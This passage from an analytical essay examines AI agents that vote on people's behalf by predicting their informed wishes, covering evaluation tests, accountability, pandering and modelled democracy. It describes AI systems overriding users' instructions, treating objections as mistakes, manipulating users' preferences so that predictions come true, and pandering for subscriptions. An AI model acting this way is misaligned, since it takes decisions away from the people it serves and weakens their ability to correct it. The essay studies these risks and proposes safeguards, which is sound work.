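Researchers could compare their predictions with the answers that the Brazilian volunteers, the American twins and the stroke patients gave. Irene's system predicts what she would want after an hour's reading. That prediction can be checked only if she reads the report, and then she can say what she wants, so the prediction is no longer needed. A patient in a coma can't give any answer to compare with a prediction, so researchers have to rely on what healthier people say about imagined situations. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients later change such preferences in ways that are hard to predict.

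A high score on expressed wishes therefore doesn't show that a system predicts idealized ones well. It may even be a bad sign, because a system that copied Irene's present opinions perfectly would always predict that the report wouldn't change her mind. Builders have to use a substitute for the missing answer, and there are three main candidates.

One is endorsement after explanation, in which the system shows Irene its reasons for a yes vote and asks whether she agrees. She may agree because the reasons are good, because the model writes persuasively, or because the vote is over and she would rather not feel cheated. A simple control is to have the system argue for the opposite vote to another group of members, with the same care and factual accuracy. If 70% endorse a yes vote after reading the case for it, and 65% endorse a no vote after reading the case against, the endorsements mostly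 measure the quality of the writing.

Another is later regret, which people report after living with the result. But it mixes the quality of a decision with luck. If gas prices halve a month after the vote, Irene may regret the heat pumps even though any well-informed person would have voted for them. She also sees only the bills for the option that won, and may get used to them. People who never learn that the system overrode them can't regret being overridden. Regret among overridden members means little unless the builder compares it with regret among similar members whose instructions the system followed.

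The best substitute is what people choose after real deliberation, because they do the thinking themselves. Their choices also show how badly models can simulate that thinking. In 2017, South Korea convened a panel of citizens to consider whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the material and 59.2% after a three-day session. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 agents from real survey records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. With all six models they tried, including a version of GPT-6, most agents ended up against resuming, with support ranging from 31% to 49%.

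The agents' debates looked convincing, but the agents ended up with nearly the same views when they couldn't see one another's contributions. Whether they changed sides depended heavily on how an argument was labeled. When the researchers presented an opposing argument as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% of agents switched. Some of the gap between the agents and the real panel may exist because the panel also heard from experts and could question them.

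*Before You Poll with LLMs* found that simulated people can change their political attitudes after reading articles that have nothing to do with politics. This matters even more for a system that predicts the effect of reading a report. After a real deliberation in the United States, people's hostility to the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among simulated people who read the same briefing, hostility fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points on three of the models. When the researchers replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, hostility still fell by 0.75 points among simulated people running on GPT-5.1 and Gemini. A builder who looked only at the size of the change might have concluded that the briefing was working.

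Real deliberation can also mislead, because the result depends on who writes the briefing and who else is in the room. Three days of expert sessions also differ from the hour of reading that Irene's system simulates. A stable average can hide people who switched in opposite directions. The Korean committee did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so researchers can use the data to test whether a model predicts the panel as a whole, but not whether it predicts any particular member.

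### A test that separates information from the model's opinion

A builder can avoid the main weakness of *From Delegates to Trustees* by choosing cases in which the evidence sometimes goes against the model's default. Suppose two cooperatives are about to vote on heat pumps. Independent engineers have found that heat pumps would save money in the first building, but would cost more than they save in the second, which is badly insulated. Both reports are honest, so the test requires no deception. It could run as follows:

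1. Members give their voting instructions. The system reads their building's report and predicts how each member would vote after reading it, and the testers lock the predictions away.
2. The testers draw lots. Half of the members in each building are paid to spend an hour with the report, while the other half spend an hour with something irrelevant, such as a history of pasta. Everyone then says how they want to vote.
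3. The system predicts again with the pasta history in place of the report.
4. The testers ask the model, without any member's data, how a typical member should vote in their own interest. This is its default, and unlike the default in the earlier experiment, it answers the same question as the trustee.

Here are some invented results for 200 readers of the report in each building.

| Share voting yes | Report in favour | Report against |
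|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 40% | 40% |
| After reading | 55% | 30% |
| System's prediction | 80% | 65% |

Readers of the two reports end up 25 points apart, but the predictions differ by only 15, so the system responds too weakly to what the reports contain. It also predicts too many yes votes in both buildings, by 30 points on average. If the model's default answer is yes, and the system predicts a similar majority after the history of pasta, the extra yes votes probably come from that default. The testers can check by running the system on a model whose default is no. If it then predicts far fewer yes votes for the same members and reports, the wishes it attributes to members depend partly on the choice of model.

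Overall accuracy would hide most of this. In the first building, 80 of the 200 readers wanted to vote yes at the start and 110 did at the end. If nobody moved from yes to no, 30 readers converted. The system predicted 160 yes votes, so even if it identified all 30 converts, it also named 50 people who didn't convert. At most, it was right about 150 of the 200 readers, or 75%, which is about as good as the best result in Brazil. But a system that predicted no change would have been right about 170 of them, or 85%. Of the 80 members the first system would have overridden, it was right about 30 at most, or 37.5%.

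Some members who read about pasta will change their minds too, because people don't always answer the same way twice. The testers should subtract those changes before they attribute any effect to the report. Two buildings also differ in ways other than their reports, so a serious test needs several buildings of each kind.

The test works only for wishes that people could form by learning something in a reasonable time. It also measures a system's record with other people, and Irene may be unlike them. The testers should therefore publish the results by income, education and political leaning as well as overall. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, no model's agreement with its default rose by more than 20 points on average, but agreement rose by 43 points for Republican profiles.

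## Make the system answerable to the person it acts for

Tests on other people can show Irene how often a system like hers misjudges members, but not whether it misjudged her last Tuesday. To find that out and get her vote back, she needs the system and the company behind it to answer to her.

### Punishment, explanation and reply

GPSA's *Social Accountability and the Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2022), a review of efforts to improve public services, treats accountability as covering both punishment and explanation, but notes that some scholars think the word has come to mean only punishment. Mansbridge distinguishes one-way "narrative" accountability, in which representatives explain and justify what they did, from two-way "deliberative" accountability, in which the people they represent can answer and either side may learn something.

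Suppose Irene's system has changed her no vote to a yes. She can punish the company by cancelling her subscription. The company can send her the reasons for the vote, but that account is one-way. It becomes two-way if she can write back that she is selling her flat in March, and someone who can still change the vote has to reply.

Irene is owed the account whether or not she means to punish anyone. *Accountability* (Waldron, 2014) uses an estate agent as the model. Because the agent is handling his client's business, he must account for it whenever she asks, even if she trusts him completely. He can't tell her to find out for herself, and he must explain things in a form she can understand, if at all possible. By this standard, Irene needs about a page with her instruction, the vote, the fact or assumption that made the difference, and a way to reverse the vote. A complete log of the system's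 calculations would not meet the standard.

The page also has to be true, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a vote that had some other cause. If the stated reason for a yes vote is that the levy was under 40 euros a month, an auditor can rerun the ballot with a levy of 60 euros. If the system still votes yes, the levy was not the reason.

Nobody can punish the model, because it loses nothing when it is switched off. Any penalty has to fall on the company, and losing one customer is rarely enough to deter it. Suppose Irene pays 36 euros a year, and a heat pump maker secretly pays the company 200 euros for every vote it changes. If members notice one changed vote in ten and then cancel, the company loses an average of 3.60 euros for every 200 it earns. Making vote changes unprofitable would take a fine of nearly 2,000 euros per detected vote. If members heard about every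 changed vote, a fine of 170 euros would be enough. Punishment therefore works much better when the company also has to give members an account of its votes.

People have less need to punish a gyroscopic representative, whom they choose for sharing their aims. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge (2008) argues that choosing this way is most efficient when representatives face unpredictable decisions and are hard to monitor, and that it relies more on explanation than on threats. This approach seems to suit software, which threats don't affect, but the company can replace the AI model overnight. In the journal version, Mansbridge adds that shared aims and fear of sanctions are always mixed in practice. Even if Irene has chosen a company well, it should face a penalty for serving her badly.

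### When every objection counts as a mistake

Explanations and penalties help Irene only if her objection is taken seriously, and with an idealizing system it may not be. The system predicted that she would say no now and yes after reading the engineer's report, so her saying no matches its prediction. The builder can then treat her complaint as another symptom of the misunderstanding the system is meant to correct.

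A little arithmetic shows where this happens. Suppose the system gives a 95% chance that an informed Irene would vote yes. The effect of her objection depends on how often the system assumes people like her object. If it assumes that uninformed members object 90% of the time, whatever they would want once informed, her objection carries no information and the figure stays at 95%. Suppose instead it assumes that 30% object when their informed answer would be yes, and 90% when it would be no. The figure then falls to

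0.95 × 0.3 / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 86%

That is just below the 87.5% needed for an override in the earlier hypothetical calculation. So an assumption Irene never sees determines whether her protest can stop the vote.

Reading the report may not help her either. The builder can say that she skimmed it, or that she read it while angry, since calm reflection is also one of the conditions. The more conditions an idealization has, the more reasons the builder has to discount what she says. Pitkin's test of persistent conflict would eventually identify such a system, but only after several votes and only if someone records the conflicts.

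Waldron distinguishes agency, in which the client chooses the standard for judging her agent, from a trust, in which the person who sets it up fixes the terms and the beneficiary is mostly passive. A company that grades Irene's objections by its own test of informed opinion has in effect put her vote in trust, although she thought she was hiring an agent.

The remedy is to stop letting the model weigh objections. If Irene objects, the system votes as she says, however confident its prediction. Ordinary code can enforce this by comparing the outgoing vote with her last message. The system may still tell her that she seems to have misread the levy. Because she has the final say, some real mistakes will get through. The one exception is a delay that the person asked for in advance, like Marek's on cigarettes after ten at night.

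Before any departure, the system should send Irene the planned vote, the reason and the deadline while she still has time to object. Someone outside the company should also see these notices and the objections, because Irene can't tell whether her case is a fluke. If 60 of the 80 members who read the report still objected, a reviewer would know that the prediction was bad.

Irene also has to be able to withdraw without paying a fee, losing her records, or waiting out a notice period during which the system goes on voting. If the only alternative is to attend every meeting in person, she may put up with overrides she dislikes. The company should let her switch to a plain delegate that casts her votes as instructed.

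### A right to correct that hardly anyone used

Habermolt, the public debating platform, gives its users most of these rights, and its records show how people use them. Each user's agent interviews them in a chat and saves what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open debates, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes a short opinion based on the file. If the user sends it to a particular debate, it first interviews them on that topic.

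Agents may then propose joint statements, and each agent ranks all the proposals. A voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs. Debates have no rounds, so when an agent adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking and recalculates the winner. The statement keeps that place in each earlier agent's ranking until that agent next runs.

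Users can edit the memory file, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. Once a week, a language model scores each action the user hasn't reviewed for the risk that it misrepresents them, and the platform emails them the riskiest one with a link to correct it. The model scores this risk by comparing the action with the memory file, so it could easily miss an error in the file itself.

Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within each debate, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The 766 unsupervised opinions, which agents wrote without consulting their users, averaged 0.745. The 33 that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 unsupervised opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer memory files did not write more distinctive opinions. The 107 opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems were just as similar,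 at 0.747.

Most likely, the model filled gaps in its knowledge of the user with its own usual answer, as digital twins do. But there were only 33 interviews, people who sit through an interview may have unusual views, and similar opinions can be accurate if the users agree. The researchers offer the comparison only as a sign of the problem.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or may not have looked at it. Because the figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, a company can't cite a low rate of corrections as evidence that its system represents people accurately.

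The few who did complain mostly had reasonable requests. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong, about half of them after an email that pointed users to risky posts. Some users toned down absolute claims, such as by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added a position that the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language. The platform's prompt may have caused some of the overstatement, since it included instructions to open with a clear claim, avoid hedging and never present both sides.

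Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a correction that the user saved. In one of the other three, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in a new draft but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up. This happened even though nobody had designed the platform to idealize users' wishes.

Correcting the memory file also changes only what the agent writes next. Opinions it has already posted in similar debates stay as they were until the user finds and fixes each one, so a single mistake creates more work the more the agent does for its user.

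Even the platform's test of its joint statements did not involve users. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement and used two language models as judges. The platform's own method did best at matching the agents' profiles and opinions, while a single model prompted to be specific wrote the statements that officials could most easily act on. We don't know whether users would have recognized either method's statements as their own.

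Irene's system therefore shouldn't treat her silence as agreement. If she doesn't answer the notice, the system should follow her instruction, unless she has deliberately chosen otherwise. Mansbridge describes two styles of oversight from political science. With "fire alarms", citizens report the wrongs they come across, and with "police patrols", officials go looking for them. She favours alarms where officials are generally honest and competent, because patrols are expensive. But alarms depend on people noticing problems, and Habermolt's users were mostly absent. An outside reviewer could patrol cheaply by phoning a random 50 of the 1,000 members whose votes the system changed in a year. If ten of them object, about 200 of the 1,000 probably would too, even if few had complained.

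### Whether the threat of dismissal helps

Cancelling a subscription is easier than correcting an opinion, so a company might hope that the threat of dismissal will keep its system honest. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models when such a threat improves decisions and when it makes them worse.

Suppose Irene's cooperative hires a human manager to make two decisions, one this year and one next. Each decision has two options, and the right one is the one members would choose if they knew enough. The manager knows which it is. The model needs four quantities:

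- p is the chance that the option members already favour is right, say 60%.
- π is the chance that the manager wants what is right for the members, say 70%. Otherwise the manager wants the opposite.
- δ is how much the manager values keeping the job for the second year, relative to getting their own way in the first. If δ is above 1, the job matters more.
- q is the chance that members find out whether the first decision was right before they vote on keeping the manager.

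If the members decide for themselves, they pick the popular option both times and can expect 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 right decisions. A manager with a secure two-year contract, whom Maskin and Tirole call a judge, picks the option the manager prefers both times and can expect 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

A "politician" has to win a vote after the first year. If q is 0 and δ is above 1, the politician panders by choosing the popular option in the first year, whatever its merits, and does as they like after winning the vote. The members get 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, which is worse than with the judge. They also learn nothing about the manager, because a good one and a bad one would have made the same choice.

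If δ is below 1, the manager acts on their own preference from the start, and the members can learn from the choice. Because the popular option is right more often than not, picking it raises the chance that the manager is on the members' side from 70% to 0.42/0.54 ≈ 78%, while an unpopular choice lowers it to 61%. The members keep a manager who made the popular choice and replace one who didn't, which raises the second year to 0.74 and the total to 1.44.

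Quick results help most. If δ × q is above 1, where q is the chance that the members find out whether the manager chose well, even a manager who cares mainly about the job picks the right option in the first year, because the members will probably find out. With δ at 2, that requires q to be above one half. The total in that case is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. When results are slower, a bad manager may behave well only some of the time, and when they are very slow, managers may go back to pandering.

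| Who decides | Right decisions if p is 60% | Right decisions if p is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The members | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| A manager with a secure contract | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| A manager who faces a vote, wants the job most, and whose results come late | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| A manager who faces a vote and cares more about the decisions | 1.44 | 1.53 |
| A manager who faces a vote, wants the job most, and whose results come quickly | 1.70 | 1.70 |

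Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials who cannot be removed are most useful when the public knows little, the facts are expensive to find out, and results are slow to appear. Politicians also have less reason than judges to pay for an engineer's report, and more reason to pay for an opinion poll. But since nobody can remove secure officials who turn out badly, Maskin and Tirole would give such officials narrower powers.

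An AI delegate resembles the first row, since it is right as often as Irene is. A trustee that she can't dismiss is right only as often as the company's aims match hers. If she can dismiss it, the company has a reason to make it pander to her so that she keeps paying for her subscription. A pandering system that claimed to serve her idealized wishes would keep concluding that an informed Irene would agree with what she already wants.

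How well dismissal works therefore depends on the decision. If the system picks a bad colour for the stairwell, Irene will know within a week. With heat pumps it may take several winters, so the threat of dismissal is weakest where she most needs someone who understands the report. A later model in Maskin and Tirole's *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics* shows that officials who face re-election may overspend to win over particular groups when voters can't see the effect on the deficit, but may become thriftier when voters can see it. Irene's system could likewise win her over with a visible discount on her bill while hiding the cost in the cooperative's loan.

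The outside reviewer can shorten the wait by comparing the system's forecasts with metered bills in buildings that already have heat pumps. Maskin (2010) points out in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?* that faster feedback may also improve the choice of candidates, because it makes the job more attractive to good officials and less attractive to bad ones. The reviewer shouldn't depend on members' star ratings or the company's goodwill, because a monitor who needs to be popular may pander too.

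The model overstates the case for trustees by assuming that officials always know the right answer, which a language model doesn't. It also counts only right decisions, regardless of who made them. Most importantly, its officials can't simply tell the public what they know, whereas Irene's system can send her the report. If reading it raises her chance of being right from 60% to 80%, her own two decisions are worth 1.6, which is more than the score of any manager in the table except the one whose results come quickly.

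### Changing the person to fit the prediction

Besides pandering to Irene by adjusting its predictions to suit her, a system could change her views to match its predictions. Suppose it predicts in January that she would favour heat pumps on reflection. Over the year it sends her cheerful stories about them, mentions the neighbours who have signed up, and puts the yes button first. In December she says yes, and the company records a correct prediction. None of the earlier safeguards catches this, because she no longer objects.

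A system that its builder rewards for accurate predictions will score better if it makes its users easier to predict, even if nobody planned for it to do so. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that a builder who judges a system only by whether it satisfies people's preferences can't distinguish one that respects them from one that has taught them what to want.

They cite several findings that make such influence plausible. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. People who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less politically polarized. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak. If Irene half forgets that the system cast her yes vote, she might likewise come to value the heat pumps more, though these studies didn't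 test decisions that software made for people.

Kanwal and Tran don't think designers can or should prevent all influence, since people's preferences change constantly and good teachers change them on purpose. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* had proposed a strict test, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that a system following this test would often do nothing. That is a serious drawback in a tutor, but less so in a voting agent, where the equivalent of doing nothing is to vote as Irene said.

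Their own proposal is to set a budget for influence. An auditor compares people who use the system with people under some baseline, and measures the gap between their average preferences at each time t:

Δ(t) = distance(average with the system, average with the baseline)

The system passes if the gaps add up to no more than a limit B and no single gap exceeds a second limit. If the comparison group never sees the engineer's report, the auditor will count honest information as influence. In Irene's cooperative, the fair comparison is therefore with a plain delegate that forwards the same documents and votes as instructed.

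Suppose the auditor assigns new members to one agent or the other by lot. An interviewer who doesn't know which agent they have asks them three times a year how much they favour heat pumps, from 0 to 100. These results are invented:

| Month | Plain delegate | Idealizing system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 4 | 41 | 45 | 4 |
| 8 | 42 | 51 | 9 |
| 12 | 43 | 58 | 15 |

The gaps add up to 28, so the system fails if B is 20. Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as a limit on the speed of change, but as written, it limits the size of the gap at each time. An auditor who cares about speed should look at how much the gap grows each time, which here is 4, 5 and then 6 points. The auditor should also look at individual changes, because averages can hide influence. If the system pushes half the members up by 20 points and the other half down by 20, the gap is zero.

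The idealizing system might explain the report better, so a gap doesn't prove manipulation. Kanwal and Tran also require that a system not increase people's factual errors, which suggests giving members a short quiz on levies and bills. If members with the idealizing system favour heat pumps more and also score higher, the system may be teaching them well, but if they score no higher than the others, something other than the facts has changed their views.

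The auditor can test the company's accuracy claims by sealing January's predictions for both groups. Suppose that in December the predictions match the views of 80% of the members who used the idealizing system, but only 60% of those who used the plain delegate. The company can fairly claim the 60%, because the other 20 points came from using the system for a year.

When users edit an opinion on Habermolt, the platform can't yet distinguish whether the agent got them wrong or they have changed their minds, perhaps after reading a joint statement. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was. Their answers would help an auditor decide which edits to investigate, though people don't always notice what changed their minds.

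The most direct test uses a low-stakes question, such as the colour of the stairwell, and members who have agreed to take part without knowing the details. For each member, the auditor picks a colour at random and records it in the system's file as the one they would want on reflection. The system then deals with members as usual for three months, after which an interviewer asks them which colour they prefer. If their answers mostly match the randomly assigned colours, the system is producing the wishes it claims to predict.

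## When the system speaks for a whole public

Irene's system casts only her vote, so she can stop it by objecting. Some proposals would extend this idea to a whole electorate by estimating what the public would want if it knew more. The boldest versions would use that estimate to govern. One person's objection would then change almost nothing, because the estimate also includes everyone else's wishes.

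### Enlightened preferences

Political scientists made such estimates long before language models existed. Larry Bartels published one for American presidential elections in 1996, and Scott Althaus published estimates for opinion polls in a 2003 book. Researchers often call the results *enlightened preferences*.

*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2022) explains the method. Researchers survey people about their opinions and about details such as age, income and religion, and give them a short quiz on politics, with questions such as which party controls the legislature. They then use a statistical model to estimate how opinions vary with quiz scores among people who share the same details. Finally, they set everyone's score to the maximum, leave everything else unchanged, and add up the predicted opinions.

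Suppose Irene's city holds a referendum on banning new gas boilers, and every voter answers four quiz questions. The researchers fit this model to the answers:

log(p/(1 − p)) = −0.8 + 0.2k + 0.6r

Here p is the chance that a person votes yes, k is the number of quiz questions they got right, and r is 1 for renters and 0 for owners. Irene owns her flat and got one question right, so the right-hand side is −0.6 and p is 35%. If k is raised to 4, the right-hand side is 0 and p is 50%. These invented figures cover the whole city:

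| Group | Share of voters | Chance of a yes now | Chance with a full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with one right answer | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Owners with four right answers | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Renters with one right answer | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| Renters with four right answers | 10% | 65% | 65% |
| Whole city | 100% | 47% | 57% |

The ban wins in the model, although it loses the referendum. The model counts Irene as half a yes because owners with full scores split evenly. It doesn't predict that she would vote yes if she were informed. The only information it uses about her is that she is an owner who got one question right.

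In real surveys the shifts are usually smaller. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus found an average change of 6.5 percentage points in collective opinion. Fully informed Americans would be less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on moral questions and on the limits of government. Bartels found that sitting presidents' parties did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, though none of the six elections he studied would have had a different winner. Information may matter more where more parties compete. Similar studies found that full information would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

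Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, using a survey of 2,194 people. Of those who reported a vote, 49.4% had backed remaining, and he estimated that 54.5% would have done so if fully informed. He defined "fully informed" as a top score on four questions about politics in general, after dropping two others as too easy. He argues that people who can answer such questions usually know much else about politics. That is plausible, but someone who knows the leader of every party may still misunderstand what a customs union is.

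The result also depends on which facts about people the model holds fixed. When Ahlstrom-Vij left out party identity and union membership, informed support for remaining was 55.7%. When he put those back and added a measure of authoritarian attitudes, it was 51.9%. He prefers to leave authoritarianism out, because learning about politics may change how people express it. Others could reply that such attitudes are part of who a voter is. He suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models, but someone still has to decide which models are reasonable.

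A deeper problem is that the model compares people who know more with other people who know less, and nobody taught these voters anything. Estlund objects that some unmeasured trait may be correlated with knowledge and also shape opinions. In Irene's city, owners who follow the news might also have more friends in the renewable energy business. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that critics should name the missing trait so that modellers can include it. He thinks critics who merely suspect that one exists are demanding a certainty that no electoral system can offer. He is right that certainty is too much to ask, but unlike an ordinary count, the 57% depends on knowing why informed people vote differently.

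### Proposals to govern by the estimate

The political philosopher Jason Brennan would let such estimates decide elections. He calls the scheme *enlightened preference voting* in *In defense of epistocracy* (2022) and regards it as a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Ahlstrom-Vij calls his own version *modelled democracy* and insists that it is democratic, since every adult still takes part. Instead of marking a ballot, voters would give a long interview about their preferences and answer the quiz, and the model's output would settle the election. He wouldn't use it for fewer than about 1,000 voters, which excludes Irene's cooperative.

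Ahlstrom-Vij's central claim is that people's real political preferences are the ones they would have if informed. Suppose someone votes to cut immigration only because she thinks it will help the economy, then learns that it will do the opposite. She will regret her vote more than she regrets a stranger's identical vote. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks this shows that she acted against what she really preferred. But people generally regret their own mistakes more than other people's because they are responsible for their own, which explains her regret without a hidden preference for the other policy. The example is also unusually simple, since she has one clear goal and one false belief. The claim is open to Berlin's complaint about rulers who speak for people's "real" selves when it is extended to whole elections.

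Ahlstrom-Vij has a better answer to the charge of paternalism. A vote helps decide how everyone must live, so correcting it need not be for the voter's own good. But a city that corrected Irene's vote for her neighbours' sake still wouldn't represent her.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most far-reaching version of the idea would cover all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed building a superintelligent AI to carry out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".

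In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his *volition*. In a harder case, Fred plans to murder Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he had outgrown it, the plan would horrify him, so the extrapolation leaves the murder out. Yudkowsky includes the condition about growing up together because people shape one another, and a prediction of how each would develop alone would miss this.

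Yudkowsky gives three reasons to trust an extrapolation less. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

*Coherence* means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It isn't a majority vote, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The essay gives no formula, but suppose each person in the larger group cares with a strength of 1 and each person in the smaller group with a strength of 10. For every 100 people, the smaller group then outweighs the larger by 100 to 60. A real calculation would have to compare how strongly different people care, and there is no agreed way to do that.

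Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the system should leave options open and wait for them to decide. It should also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks that might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. If the predictions become too chaotic, an early version should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Modelled democracy lacks this caution because an election has to produce a winner.

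In practice, whoever builds the system decides to run it. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky argued that if the AI works correctly, switching it on is an act of humanity's extrapolated will, which can then change or replace the system. But humanity's approval is only predicted, and the prediction comes from the same system whose launch needs approval. Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts is especially strong here because the launch would be hard to undo.

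Yudkowsky is much stricter about human rulers than about AI. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, because people predict one another badly and love to meddle. He thinks different precautions apply to AI, and that a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it would hardly be helping him. Still, people would choose how the AI extrapolates volition, and the same urge to meddle might influence their choice.

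### The public has not changed its mind

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has made the best-known objection to governing by informed opinion, though she is writing about panels of people, not software. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) discusses *mini-publics*, randomly chosen groups of citizens who study and debate an issue, like the Korean panel on nuclear reactors. Some reformers want to make the panels' decisions binding, arguing that the members resemble the rest of the public but are better informed.

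Lafont replies that these two advantages undermine each other. At the start, the panel's members think much as everybody else does. Several days of study change their opinions, as intended, so they no longer speak for people who haven't studied. Reformers could appeal instead to the quality of the panel's judgment, but then they would have to explain why experts shouldn't decide, and why the public should vote on anything. Lafont sums up the dispute as "whether the counterfactual or the actual people should rule".

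The objection applies even more clearly to a statistical model, because members of a mini-public have at least changed their own minds. In Irene's city, 47% want the ban, and the 57% is the model's estimate, which doesn't correspond to any actual group of people.

Lafont's second worry is *blind deference*, which means obeying a decision without being able to tell whether it reflects your own values. If you trust Oxfam on poverty, she points out, you can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. A representative panel includes people from both camps, and when it splits, the minority has studied as hard as the majority. Irene therefore can't assume she would have sided with the informed majority. In the model, her odds of doing so are even, and 43% of the fully informed city still votes no.

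Ahlstrom-Vij agrees that people still disagree when they are better informed. He cites research suggesting that well-informed people divide more sharply along party lines, and he wouldn't want a model to remove the differences in values behind that division. But if learning more divides people, humanity's extrapolated wishes may cohere on very little, and Yudkowsky's system would rarely act. Yudkowsky might hope that growing up together would bring people closer, but nobody can check whether it would.

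Lafont also doubts that bypassing the public works for long. Pettit proposed a commission of experts and ordinary citizens to oversee criminal sentencing, because politicians can exploit a horrific crime to win votes for harsher punishments. Lafont answers that the uninformed public would remain as easy to stir up, and might turn on the commission. She thinks politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty in Europe because most people there have settled the question for themselves.

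Her standard is demanding, since hardly anybody examines every law they obey and people routinely defer to courts and central banks. Yet in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, she denies that theories requiring blind deference are theories of democracy. A defender of modelled democracy could make deference less blind by publishing the quiz, the data and the model's record. That would show people what they were deferring to, but it wouldn't mean they had changed their minds about boilers.

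### Equal standing, whatever the results

Other critics would object even if the estimate were perfect. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) lists six things that make democracy valuable, and better decisions are only one of them. Some people will always hold more power than others, but an equal vote affirms that everyone has the same standing and that those in power answer to everyone. Voting also lets citizens take part in public life, helps them find compromises that losers can accept, and gives them chances to change one another's minds.

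Ahlstrom-Vij replies that voting is only a means of making government follow people's preferences. If "democracy" requires voting, he considers that a problem with the word rather than with his scheme. He adds that the scheme excludes nobody.

Everyone does take part, but their influence could be very unequal. Suppose a third of voters get no quiz questions right, a third get two and a third get all four, and these groups vote 40%, 50% and 60% yes. A straight line through these figures predicts that a fully informed public would vote 60% yes. Suppose some of the least informed voters then switch from yes to no, and their group's yes share falls to 34%. The best-fitting line becomes steeper and its prediction for a full score rises to 61%, so their no votes have helped the yes side. The modeller could avoid this by using only the answers of people with full scores, but then the other two thirds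 of voters would have no influence. A real model with many personal details would be more complicated, but its estimate of what informed people want would still depend mainly on informed people's answers.

The philosopher Theodore Lechterman thinks defenders of democracy should be less confident that they can resist such schemes. In *The Perfect Politician*, he cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. He imagines an "algocrat", a system that has read everything, knows what citizens want, and governs by its own judgment of justice and the common good. In this report's terms, the algocrat is a trustee for everyone, and it may set aside people's wishes, whether or not they are informed.

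Many philosophers defend democracy because it tends to produce peace, prosperity and respect for rights. Lechterman argues that if an algocrat reliably did better, these philosophers would have to regard handing over power as a moral duty. Hannon, in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, holds that the case for democracy can rest on the quality of its decisions, and anyone who agrees has to take the algocrat seriously.

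Lechterman doubts that defenders of equal standing are better placed, although they seem to be. They object to kings and oligarchs because such rulers stand above their fellow citizens. An algocrat isn't a fellow citizen, so its rule need not make anyone feel inferior to a neighbour. This argument works only if no person controls the machine. Someone would have to build it, maintain it and decide when it needed repair, and those people would stand above everyone else. Lechterman's thought experiment leaves them out, so although it is a good way to test what we value, it is of little help in judging any system a company could sell.

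The remaining reply is that people would feel alienated in a society they had no part in making. Lechterman doesn't know how much this should count against large reductions in injustice. The objection also applies to a system that followed people's idealized wishes, though such a system might seem less alien than an algocrat because it would start from their own values. Citizens don't do anything when a model predicts their wishes, so the laws would still not result from anything they did.

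### A proxy for every citizen

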